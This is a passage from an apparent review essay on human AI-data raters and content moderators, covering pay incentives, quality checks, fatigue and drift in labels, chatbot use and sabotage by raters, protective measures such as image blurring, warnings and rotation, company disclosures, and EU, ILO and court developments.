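Doubling the base pay reduced both cheating and sabotage, and callers raised significantly more in donations. Flory and colleagues attribute this to gratitude, because the higher rate was a surprise and the instructions pointed out that it was more than the job advertisement had promised. But the prize also mattered less with the higher base, because the winner earned only one and a half times as much as the loser, instead of twice as much. No group got a flat $20 an hour, which would have shown whether the extra money worked without competition.

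The effect of a surprise raise may not last beyond one shift. It also can't tell us how people would respond to a pay cut, and raters on several platforms describe rates that fall during a project. If people work more honestly after an unexpected raise, they might become careless after a cut, but the two reactions may not be equally strong. The callers had no continuing job to lose, so the experiment can't show how job insecurity affects honesty.

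The clearest lesson for raters is that competition can encourage dishonest work. A platform that gives the next project to whoever completes the most comparisons creates a contest much like the one in the call center, and skipping a fact-check is harder to detect than skipping a phone call. An hourly rate removes some of the temptation to skip checks, but not the temptation to work slowly. The Mechanical Turk game described by Lehmann also suggests that fixed pay can help, since workers who received it were more truthful than those paid under a scheme meant to reward honesty.

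### Checks with known answers

Data companies often check raters by slipping in items with known answers, as Scale AI did for OpenAI. This lets them check the work itself, and a rater who can't tell which items count has to be careful with all of them. The random check of one box in four worked the same way.

Test questions with known answers can improve accuracy when those answers are correct. They identify people who click at random, and a rater who learns why she was wrong about a drug dosage may get the next dosage right. But a rater's score can also rise because she has learned what the checker likes.

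Even a rater who exceeds the required standard on average can have a strong incentive to guess what the checker would choose. Suppose her honest choices match the checker's 80% of the time, and she must match on at least 15 of 20 hidden items each week. She will fail in about 20% of weeks by chance. If she works out the checker's preferences and matches 90% of the time, she will fail in only about 1%. If one failure would lose her the project, this difference gives her a strong reason to stop reporting her own judgment.

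Mistakes in the answer key cause a similar problem on factual tasks. Suppose a content moderator is always right, but 5% of the checker's answers are wrong. With 100 checked decisions a week and a target of 95%, the moderator will miss the target in about 38% of weeks, while one who has learned to copy the checker's mistakes will never miss it. The moderators in Kenya who are scored by software describe this kind of pressure.

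Imitation can be hard to see in ordinary quality reports because it raises both scores and agreement. A developer could measure it by randomly assigning raters to two groups and giving each group a different answer key for pairs in which either choice is acceptable. One key would favor warm replies and the other brisk ones. All raters would then compare new pairs without having their choices scored. If the warm-key group chose more warm replies than the other group, the checks would have changed the raters' labels without making those labels more accurate.

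Such an experiment would be practical because, with one unscored label per rater, about 390 raters in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. If raters believed that nobody was scoring the new pairs, a difference would suggest that they had adopted the checker's taste as their own and were not just misreporting their preferences.

### Oversight of factual and subjective ratings

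For factual labels, the evidence favors checking a random sample against well-verified answers. Employers should explain the purpose of the checks, correct the answer key when a rater proves it wrong, and pay what they promised. Much less evidence supports recording keystrokes and idle time, which adds stress without a demonstrated gain in accuracy. Penalties are a harder choice because checks that seem too weak to catch anyone may achieve nothing, as with the €1 penalty, while harsh penalties also fall on honest people who are unlucky or know more than the checker. Several checks with small consequences would be safer than one that can end a contract.

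None of the experiments tested that whole package, so the case for it rests on combining findings from coin identification, phone calls and small online tasks. The results on effort probably apply best to rating, since a resentful or hurried person can skim two chatbot answers as easily as she can misidentify a coin. The results on deterrence apply less well. Fear of a check stops telemarketers from inventing pledges, but on matters of taste it may lead raters to give the checker's opinion instead of their own.

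An employer could check subjective work without an answer key by asking raters to repeat some comparisons, but penalizing inconsistency would create another bad incentive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported a small test in which honest raters sometimes chose differently the second time. A rater who always picked the longer answer would be consistent every time without reading either one. Repeated comparisons are therefore more useful for finding unclear instructions or tired teams than for deciding who gets paid.

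## Fatigue and drift in annotation records

Annotation software can record who gave each label and when. Researchers have searched these records for signs of fatigue, such as long runs of the same answer, and for drift, a gradual change in how someone labels similar items. These studies covered label quality, but none measured wellbeing, and few of their participants were paid to rate AI outputs.

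### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a project that labeled tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Three undergraduates, all native speakers, labeled the tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets.

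The students' agreement score fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With five possible labels, this means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

Their labels also became more repetitive. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 to 1.5 in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two students and weaker for the third. From the fifth batch, when agreement fell most sharply, the same two students produced more runs of five or more identical labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the repetition as "autopilot" labeling, in which people apply a label without much thought.

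But longer runs can have an innocent cause. If tweets arrive in random order, a careful person's average run depends on how common each label is:

average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

If a third of the tweets are positive, a third negative and a third neutral, the average run is 1.5. If only a tenth are positive and the rest are split evenly between negative and neutral, it is 1.7. The run-length measure doesn't adjust for the mix of tweets, so a change in that mix could explain much of the increase even if no one lost concentration.

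Speed was no better as a sign of trouble. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training round to under nine by the sixth batch, but the biggest drop came early, while agreement was still high. Some of the speedup probably came from practice. The students also worked at about the same pace whether or not they agreed on a tweet.

Agreement was most closely linked to how far apart in time the students labeled the same tweet. The agreement score was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and ideas about borderline cases.

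Another possibility is that the students sometimes sat together and talked. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still discuss them, and they labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other even though many tweets were hard to classify. If they conferred, the early agreement was inflated and the later labels were more independent. If the students went from labeling every tweet within a minute of each other to labeling every tweet days apart, that change would be enough to lower the score by 33 points, about as much as it fell.

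The closest evidence this study has about wellbeing is the students' workload, since nobody asked them whether they were tired or stressed. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester, so the students may have fitted the work around their courses. Three people are too few to show how common any of these patterns are.

### What hidden repeats can detect

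A hidden repeat is an item that a rater has already labeled and sees again without being told. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers on language processing. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase, mainly as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. In each of two batches, 40 early items came up again later.

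The first annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeated items the same label as before, and the second did for 67. Three of the first annotator's labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, so there was no sign of a shift in one direction. This is only weak evidence against a shift, because with seven changes a standard test would have detected one only if all seven had gone the same way. The second annotator had two changes to "annoying" and none from it.

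The repeated items couldn't be used to detect a change between batches, because each repeat appeared in the same batch as its original. The researchers labeled the two batches on different days, and the second annotator found 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. The increase may have been due to chance (p = .07 for the trend across the whole sequence).

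In a later set of items, the first annotator's rate for 2026 papers rose from about 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second's dropped to 5.0%. The first annotator had reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. If these changes were real drift, the annotators drifted in opposite directions, and averaging their labels would have hidden some of it.

Much of the disagreement between these two annotators came from a lasting difference in taste. One found 91 uses annoying and the other 66, but they agreed on only 19. On repeated items, each was much more consistent with their own earlier "annoying" labels than with the other person's. From the agreement figures alone, a manager might have mistaken this difference for carelessness by one or both of them.

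Hidden repeats can also reveal a shift in labelers' judgments that doesn't show up in their agreement with each other. Suppose two safety labelers each mark the same 30 of 100 chatbot replies as cruel. A month later they see the replies again, and both mark only the same 20 of those 30. They agree perfectly both times, but each has changed ten labels from "cruel" to "acceptable" and none from "acceptable" to "cruel". Careless mistakes would usually produce changes in both directions.

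Showing a rater the same item again can't reveal a bias the rater already had the first time. Raters may also remember their first answer, which would make them seem more consistent than they are.

### Signals that predict errors without explaining them

A developer could use labeling speed and time on shift to decide how much to trust each label. To test this, the developer could give less weight to labels made quickly or late in a shift, train a model on the weighted data, and check whether it predicts a separate set of reliable labels better than a model trained on the unweighted data. An improvement would show that the signals were useful, but not that tired or unhappy raters had caused the errors.

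Suppose a platform gives raters easy comparisons first and harder ones later, and errors rise from 10% in the first hour to 20% in the sixth. Giving late labels less weight would improve the data even if rested raters would have made just as many mistakes on the harder comparisons. The platform would have to randomize the order of the comparisons to find out whether fatigue mattered.

Timestamps also reflect conditions that raters don't control, such as the short time limits that American data workers described in the CWA union's survey. Two-thirds of respondents said they spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A two-hour gap in a rater's record might therefore be a rest or an unpaid wait for tasks.

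*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that uses people's past accuracy, mood and fatigue to choose who should label each item. In tests with simulated annotators, it led to fewer labeling errors than a system that ignored mood and fatigue. Mortágua programmed fatigue to lower the annotators' performance by 2% or 4%, so the result shows that a company could benefit from tracking mood and fatigue if they have the assumed effects, but it is not evidence that they do. The experiments on real crowd workers' moods had mixed results.

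### Answers from chatbots and deliberate bad choices

Some work that looks steady may come from a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. One said that contractors used AI "all the time" and that companies constantly dismissed people for it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, summarizes a New Scientist investigation that also found many paid AI trainers using chatbots for their tasks.

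Neither report establishes what share of raters do this. The available estimates are for crowd workers answering written surveys or doing other writing tasks, and they vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin paid people $1.25 to complete a five-minute survey about drones and privacy while software recorded their typing and pasting (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged probable AI use by 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but each group had only about 50 people, and they could not confirm that the flagged answers came from AI. They also describe earlier studies, including one that estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used AI to summarize texts and another in which 34% of participants in an online survey admitted using it.

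The problem also affects data about AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 of them partly to evaluate model outputs. Of the 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of those had kept such answers in their data without marking them. The number who received AI-written answers could be far higher, since the survey counted only researchers who noticed them.

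These estimates can't be applied directly to preference labels, because a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks its choice leaves no text to examine. Her labels might also look excellent in the usual records, because a chatbot doesn't get tired and may choose the same answer each time. If several raters used the same chatbot, their agreement would probably rise too.

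Reviewers therefore rely on indirect signs, and may accuse honest people. On the OpenAI projects, they look for repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. But raters may also become fast with practice, as the Setswana students did. An internal document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them not to explain their suspicions to the person they are reviewing. A rater who doesn't know why a reviewer suspects her will find it hard to defend herself.

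Little is known about why people use AI for this work. One dismissed contractor told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and described getting no joy or sense of contributing to society from the work. Low morale may have contributed, though this is one person's explanation after losing the job. The retail expert on a Mercor project blamed a shortened deadline. Xu and Malkin describe a study in which 17 online participants said they used AI to polish their answers, not to create them. They also point out that people who work only for the payment may want to finish quickly.

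A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the models. The contractor mentioned having felt guilty about doing this kind of work, and doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That doubt is reasonable when many raters contribute equally. Suppose honest raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one rater in 300 reverses every choice, the average falls only to 79.8%. But a few people can dominate a dataset, as they did with *WebGPT*. A saboteur who contributed a tenth of a dataset would lower the average to 74% and shrink the gap in reward between the two answers by about a quarter.

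A saboteur could reverse the same preference twice and look perfectly consistent, so hidden repeats wouldn't expose them, but items with known answers would. Hidden repeats would more easily catch someone who chose at random, because that person would repeat a two-way choice only about half the time.

### An audit that a laboratory could run

A laboratory and its vendors could combine their records to test whether working conditions change labels. For each label, they would need to know who gave it, when, under which version of the instructions, and what that person had worked on before. They would also need:

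- each rater's history of exposure to disturbing material, with dates and hours,
- breaks, recorded separately from time spent waiting for tasks,
- contract type, pay, time limits and renewal dates,
- the order of tasks and how the platform assigned them,
- the model versions that produced the answers.

The central comparison would use a fixed set of answer pairs, some about grief or loneliness and others about neutral subjects such as spreadsheets. Raters would judge these pairs before and after several weeks of labeling disturbing material. Colleagues who spent the same weeks on ordinary tasks would judge them too.

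Suppose the share of warm replies that raters choose rises from 52% to 58% among those exposed to disturbing material and from 51% to 54% among their colleagues. A change that affected everyone, such as practice or a new instruction to reward kindness, probably explains three percentage points of the exposed group's increase. The other three might be due to the disturbing material. This holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison could be misleading if managers give disturbing work to people they consider tough, or change the instructions for only one group. Assigning the work at random among raters who have agreed to do it would prevent the first problem.

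Without a fixed set of pairs, a change in the mix of tasks could look like a change in judgment. For example, a rater might prefer the warm reply on 70% of prompts about grief and 40% of prompts about work. If the share of grief prompts rises from 20% to 60%, her overall rate of choosing warm replies rises from 46% to 58%, though her judgment hasn't changed.

Departures could similarly mislead the audit. If the most distressed raters leave, the remaining team's average may shift or stay stable for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgment. Analysts should compare each rater's labels with that rater's earlier ones and report how many people left each group.

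The audit would also need enough repeated pairs. If raters change about a fifth of their answers by chance, similar to the rate in the "rather than" study, the audit would need about 155 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of ten points within one group. Detecting a three-point shift would take around 1,700 pairs, or about 43 for each of 40 contractors, and more if raters differ in how much they shift. Comparing the exposed group with its colleagues would take even more pairs, because both groups' changes are uncertain.

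The laboratory could separately test the effect of job insecurity by checking whether raters match the checker's taste more often in the weeks before their contracts are due for renewal, using pairs where both answers are acceptable. Similar pairs on which raters aren't scored would help show whether those raters were misreporting their preferences or had adopted the checker's taste.

These records can link labels to conditions such as exposure and insecure contracts, but not to how raters feel. To measure that, the laboratory would need to give raters a short, voluntary wellbeing questionnaire at each round of repeated pairs. An outside researcher should hold the answers and match them with the labels, so that managers never see how raters answered.

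## Protective measures, company practice and law

A protective measure can help workers but make their labels less accurate. If an employer blurred images beyond recognition, moderators might sleep better, but they couldn't tell which images were violent. Most researchers who have tested such measures looked only at how participants felt. Almost all of those participants moderated images, videos or posts rather than rating chatbot answers.

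### Blurred and gray images

Trials of altered images are the most useful evidence, because some of them measured accuracy and speed as well as mood. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six ways of showing disturbing pictures to workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sorted three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Some saw the images unblurred, and others saw a medium or strong blur that they couldn't remove. The other three groups started with a strong blur. One group could reduce it with a slider, another could click to reveal small areas permanently, and the third could hover the mouse over an area to see it briefly. Afterwards, workers answered questions about their mood and how a job like this would affect them.

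| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who would feel "emotionally drained" by the job |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Workers who could hover to remove the blur were as accurate as those who saw everything unblurred, and they expected significantly less exhaustion from the job. The slider group reported more positive moods than the unblurred group. None of the adjustable designs reduced negative moods, and no design significantly changed speed. Control over the blur didn't always lower expected exhaustion, which was highest among workers who had to click repeatedly.

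The result for hovering is promising but tentative. The percentages suggest groups of only 30 to 38 people, so the gap between 40% and 18% would be 12 of 30 people versus 7 of 38. Workers had also done the task for only about 15 minutes when they imagined doing it full-time. The researchers had removed ambiguous images, which are the ones a moderator would most need to see clearly. The slider's 4.5-point loss of accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but a loss of that size would matter to a company that expects moderators to be right more than 95% of the time.

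Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied Google moderators during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either grayscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Grayscale improved positive moods, and moderators could still identify the most violent material. Blurring irritated moderators and made their moods less positive, even though they could hover to see the original. Hovering may annoy people with a long queue more than people who see only nine images. Neither change affected negative moods. Each moderator saw the unaltered images first, so the improvement with grayscale could be because the second two weeks were easier or because moderators expected grayscale to help.

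Larger experiments with mock moderators have been less encouraging. When psychologists randomly assigned 309 people to ordinary, gray or blurred images, neither alteration reduced anxiety, bad moods or intrusive memories. Those who saw blurred images tried hard to imagine the hidden details, which may have undone any benefit. In a second experiment, 365 people could choose a format, and 70% chose ordinary images, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. People caught nearly all of the clear violations in every format, but a blur light enough to preserve accuracy may not protect moderators.

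Adjustable blur is still worth offering because it costs little and doesn't seem to harm accuracy on clear cases. But it doesn't help most AI raters, who work with text and have to read a conversation to judge, for example, whether a chatbot answered a suicidal user well.

### Breaks and exposure limits

Employers can also change what moderators see. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* describes one online experiment and two controlled studies of six techniques for video moderation. Mixing in positive videos or making the footage look like a cartoon significantly reduced negative emotions.

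Experienced moderators may be harder to help. *Awe Versus Aww* tested whether looking at pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would make moderation less upsetting. More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts. The researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably canceled most of the benefit, since the longer people had worked as moderators, the worse they felt.

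Interrupting moderators' work with pleasant videos could also change their labels. People's ratings sometimes depend on the previous item, so a mildly violent clip might look worse after a video of a puppy than after one of a beheading. An employer who adds such videos should check whether moderators still apply the same standard.

There is little evidence on how much disturbing material moderators can safely view. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, quote a Facebook psychologist who said science had not established a threshold. No published trial appears to have assigned moderators to different daily limits, and survey findings conflict on whether longer exposure does more harm. Steiger and colleagues therefore draw on other jobs. Police who investigated child abuse images recommended daily limits, alternating with other tasks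 and starting with small amounts.

Even ordinary material can distress annotators when there is a lot of it. Annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, had nightmares after intensive work on news articles. Their managers set aside about an hour every other week for activities such as painting or a walk in the park. The breaks were a sensible response, but Steiger and colleagues report no comparison with a team that didn't take them and no measure of label quality. An employer could easily run a trial with both by varying the timetable between teams and giving everyone the same hidden repeat items.

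### Counseling and coping skills

Most of the evidence for psychological support also comes from other occupations. Steiger and colleagues, two of whom worked for the moderation company TaskUs, describe a two-year study in which police officers learned relaxation techniques and mentally rehearsed difficult situations, and the results supported this approach. They also cite a meta-analysis that found stress-management programs effective, especially those using cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Distraction worked less well, though it seems to be the most common kind of care for moderators. Anxiety, stress and depression fell for most employees who used workplace counseling, but people often seek counseling when they feel worst, and some would have improved without it.

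None of this shows that support makes moderators' decisions more accurate. Some coping skills could even change how moderators label posts, as deep acting might. An employer could test for this by having moderators judge the same posts before and after the training, with colleagues still waiting for it as a comparison group.

Steiger and colleagues recommend that companies measure moderators' general mental health before they see any disturbing content, then monthly for the first year. This would supply the baseline that surveys of moderators have lacked, but only if moderators answer honestly. They have reason to be wary, because according to news reports cited in their review, counselors were pressured to reveal what moderators had told them. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety and health agency, recommends keeping mental health support separate from performance reviews and discipline, and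 continuing it after a contract ends.

### Warnings before a task

Crowd workers rarely have an employer who provides counseling, so their main protection is often a chance to avoid distressing material. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, people who write and post tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The designers' tasks included labeling hate speech and writing prompts meant to draw violent answers from a model.

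These designers had no common standard for warning workers. Some described the risk explicitly, even naming possible reactions such as fear and depression. Others thought an accurate task description was enough, or added keywords such as "toxicity" and left workers to infer the rest. One designer assumed that regular internet use had already desensitized most workers. Another changed his mind about the risk after a worker reported getting PTSD from a task.

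They also disagreed about how warnings affect the data. One had noticed that poorly warned workers gave more short, vague answers, and thought they might be avoiding painful memories. Several believed that clear warnings attracted careful workers by building a good reputation. Others feared that warnings would influence workers' answers. For example, raters told that a task is about bias in job advertisements may find bias they would otherwise have missed. These are impressions from people who needed to finish a dataset, and the interviews didn't include a comparison of warned and unwarned workers' labels.

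Such a comparison would have to separate any effect a warning has on who takes part from any effect it has on how they judge. A designer could warn everyone during recruitment, giving them the information they need to refuse, and then show a more detailed reminder to a random half of those who agree, just before they start. Any difference between the two groups' labels would come from the reminder, provided few people drop out after reading it.

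For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held separate sessions in which 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three representatives of crowdsourcing platforms helped design better warnings. The workers wanted to know what kind of material they would see and how severe it was. Some liked filters that would hide whole categories of task, but others preferred to decide case by case because a filter could leave them with less work.

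A warning also doesn't help if the worker reaches the upsetting material halfway through a task and can't stop. One worker in these sessions found part of a task stressful but felt she had to finish it because she couldn't skip that part. In the earlier interviews, a designer told workers that leaving early wouldn't count against them, but they would lose their pay for the task. One designer pointed out that his platform asked for feedback only at the end, so people who left because the material upset them never saw the form.

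### Who remains when others opt out

Warnings and filters protect people by letting them leave, but those who leave might have judged the material differently from those who stay. Some designers interviewed by Qian and colleagues avoided screening tools for this reason. One wanted to include marginalized groups, and another switched off the sensitivity filter because he needed people who would react to the content.

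Suppose 100 raters judge whether a chatbot's joke about a minority is harmful. Thirty of them belong to that minority, and 80% of these call it harmful, compared with 40% of the other 70. In total, 52 raters call it harmful. If 20 of the 30 opt out after a warning, 8 of the remaining 10 minority raters and 28 of the other 70 call it harmful, or 36 out of 80. The majority verdict changes to harmless only because some raters opted out.

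This example probably exaggerates the gap for most items, but the direction of the gap matters more than its size. Experience of abuse is a common reason to opt out, and targets of online abuse also tend to label more comments as toxic. Those who stay may include workers who have become used to the material, as one worker in the design sessions said he had.

A developer could correct the count by giving each of the ten remaining minority raters three times the weight, which brings the result back to 52%. The corrected figure would be only as precise as one from about 63 equally weighted raters. The people who left may well have been stricter than the ten who stayed, in which case the corrected figure would also be wrong.

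Distressed people who stay in the task may rush or give vague answers, so keeping them there isn't a reliable solution either. Developers can do better by recruiting more people from the affected group and giving each of them fewer items. If a third of those invited agree, the developer can invite 90 to get 30. This costs more and doesn't remove the difference between people who agree and people who refuse. Developers should therefore record how many people from each group opted out, so that anyone using the labels can see which groups are underrepresented.

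### Rotation and paid refusal

Rotation spreads disturbing work over more people, and the schedule may matter as much as the total. For example, a company that needs ten people a day to review violent videos and has 50 trained staff could have each person review videos one day in five or for a fifth of every day. Both schedules cover the work, but the second exposes everyone to violence every day. Moderators with daily exposure report more distress than those with occasional exposure, which is a reason to prefer whole days away from the material.

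However, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that rotation could also carry the effects of disturbing work into preference labels. Until somebody tests this, a cautious developer would rotate safety labelers onto factual or technical tasks instead of emotional conversations.

Paid refusal removes the financial penalty for opting out, but the terms have to be fair. A platform executive in the design sessions suggested letting workers swap a harmful question for five harmless ones. In one version, a worker who refused would do more work for the same pay. If every question took a minute, refusing would cut her hourly rate by 80%. An equal hourly rate would make the choice freer, although the platform would need enough harmless work for everyone who refused.

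Workers also proposed partial pay for people who stop midway. One task designer said he would still want their data, in which case the cost per label needn't rise. Extra pay for disturbing work is more difficult. One worker earned $12.50 an hour for such work, and several thought $30 to $50 would be appropriate. Some designers worried that a premium would tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warning. That worry is reasonable, but low pay also creates pressure, because workers who need the money can't afford to turn tasks down.

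### Leaving the worst material to AI

Software can keep people from having to see some harmful material at all. Companies keep databases of digital fingerprints for known child abuse and terrorist material, so software can remove uploaded copies without another person having to look at them. AI classifiers also assess material that nobody has seen before.

People still have to label the data that trains a classifier, and label more when the rules change. Sama's workers in Nairobi labeled descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI partly so that it could build such a filter. If labelers have become numb to violence, the classifier will learn their more lenient standard and apply it to everything it screens.

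AI screening can reduce total exposure while making the remaining jobs harder. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 break its rules. Each moderator reviews 400 posts a day, so the platform needs 25 moderators, who see 40 violations each. A classifier takes over the 8,800 clearest posts, including 800 violations. The remaining 1,200 posts need only three moderators, but each now sees about 67 violations a day. Total human exposure falls by 80%, and the other 22 moderators no longer see any violations, though they may have lost their jobs.

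Once a classifier removes the most obvious cases, the remaining posts may be less gory, but they take more thought, and there are no easy ones to provide relief. If moderators are right about 99% of clear posts and 80% of hard ones, their average accuracy falls from 96.7% to 80% when the clear posts disappear. A company that kept a 95% target would be punishing them for a change in the work. It should set a new target and lower the daily quota.

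EU-OSHA reports that AI makes more than 90% of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, but it cites investigations that found that the number of human moderators is still large and growing. People who rate AI responses may also be left with the harder cases, such as a borderline reply to someone who mentions suicide.

### What companies disclose

Workers can get less support than companies promise. Accenture, which supplied moderators to Facebook, said the moderators had unlimited wellness time and counselors on demand. But Steiger and colleagues describe reporting in which moderators showed management documents that limited wellness time to 45 minutes a week, or nine minutes a day.

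Vendors have a commercial reason to care about wellbeing. TaskUs' *Measuring Content Moderator Wellness* links moderators' psychological strain to "lower performance, increased absenteeism and accelerated attrition", and to higher hiring and training costs. This fits the theory that burnt-out workers withdraw, but "performance" could mean speed, attendance or accuracy. A company that buys labels would need to know which of these got worse, and by how much.

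AI laboratories have made commitments too. In its system card for the Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, Anthropic said it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards for crowd workers. It left the details of those standards to its contracts with suppliers. The card gives no pay rates, exposure limits or survey results for raters, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the commitment is working. A general promise isn't enough, because most respondents to the American union survey said their employers offered no mental health support.

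OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper came somewhat closer to reporting both wellbeing and label quality. It included figures on agreement between raters and a small satisfaction survey, in which contractors generally said they enjoyed the work and felt fairly paid. OpenAI did not report whether the less satisfied contractors gave different labels.

Company disclosures would be more useful if they reported how much raters earned per hour when unpaid waiting time is counted, how many hours they spent on disturbing material, and how many opted out or left. Companies should report these figures alongside the results of hidden repeats, in which raters unknowingly judge the same item again. They should also disclose what their monitoring software records and why, since workers tend to accept monitoring more readily when it is transparent.

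### European and international rules

Raters' legal protection depends on where they work and whether the law treats them as employees. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, applies to people who work through digital platforms within the EU. Someone in Spain who rates chatbot answers through an American platform could therefore benefit, but someone doing the same work in Nairobi could not.

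The directive protects employees more than it protects self-employed people. EU-OSHA explains that platforms must assess whether their automated monitoring and decision systems endanger platform workers' health, including their mental health. This duty covers people with an employment relationship. Self-employed raters generally fall outside EU workplace safety law and may have no way to get psychological harm recognized as work-related. Some could gain employee status under another part of the directive, which requires courts to presume employment when the facts show that a platform controls the work.

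Self-employed raters do share one protection with employees, a ban on using automated systems to process data about their emotional or psychological state. The ban could prevent a platform from assigning items to raters based on software's estimate of their mood, even if that would improve the labels. A voluntary questionnaire held by an independent researcher, and never used in decisions about individuals, is easier to reconcile with the ban. In countries that missed the December deadline, raters will usually have to wait for national legislation before they can enforce these rights against a private company.

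Employees of outsourcing offices in the EU already have a general right to a safe workplace, and this right covers mental health. EU-OSHA expects the EU's due diligence directive to cover moderation work for large companies. Once the directive applies, those companies will have to look for serious harm in their business partners' operations, which may include labeling offices outside Europe.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has been working on global standards for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that these should be a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation. ILO conventions bind only countries that ratify them and normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so no rater could rely on this one in December 2026.

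### Lawsuits in Kenya and the United States

The main court cases concern content moderators. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, over his working conditions and the trauma he said they caused. More than 180 other moderators brought a case in 2023 over their dismissal, and the severe PTSD diagnoses reported in December 2024 came from that case. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the cases to proceed. A final ruling against Meta could help AI labelers in similar offices, because it would make a client responsible for its contractor's workers.

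In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators who had developed PTSD and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people who had worked for Facebook's contractors in four states, and most were due at least $1,000. Facebook also agreed to provide more counseling and to show videos in black and white with the sound off by default. Black and white display had improved positive moods in Google's trial but had no proven effect on trauma. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the work had caused the moderators' illnesses.

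In January 2025 contractors sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had exposed them to prompts about violence and abuse without adequate protection. Scale AI had engaged them as independent contractors, so they lacked the workplace protections that employees have. Workers have also sued Scale AI and Surge AI over unpaid time and their status as contractors. Those claims matter to more raters, including professionals who never see disturbing material but can suddenly lose their income.
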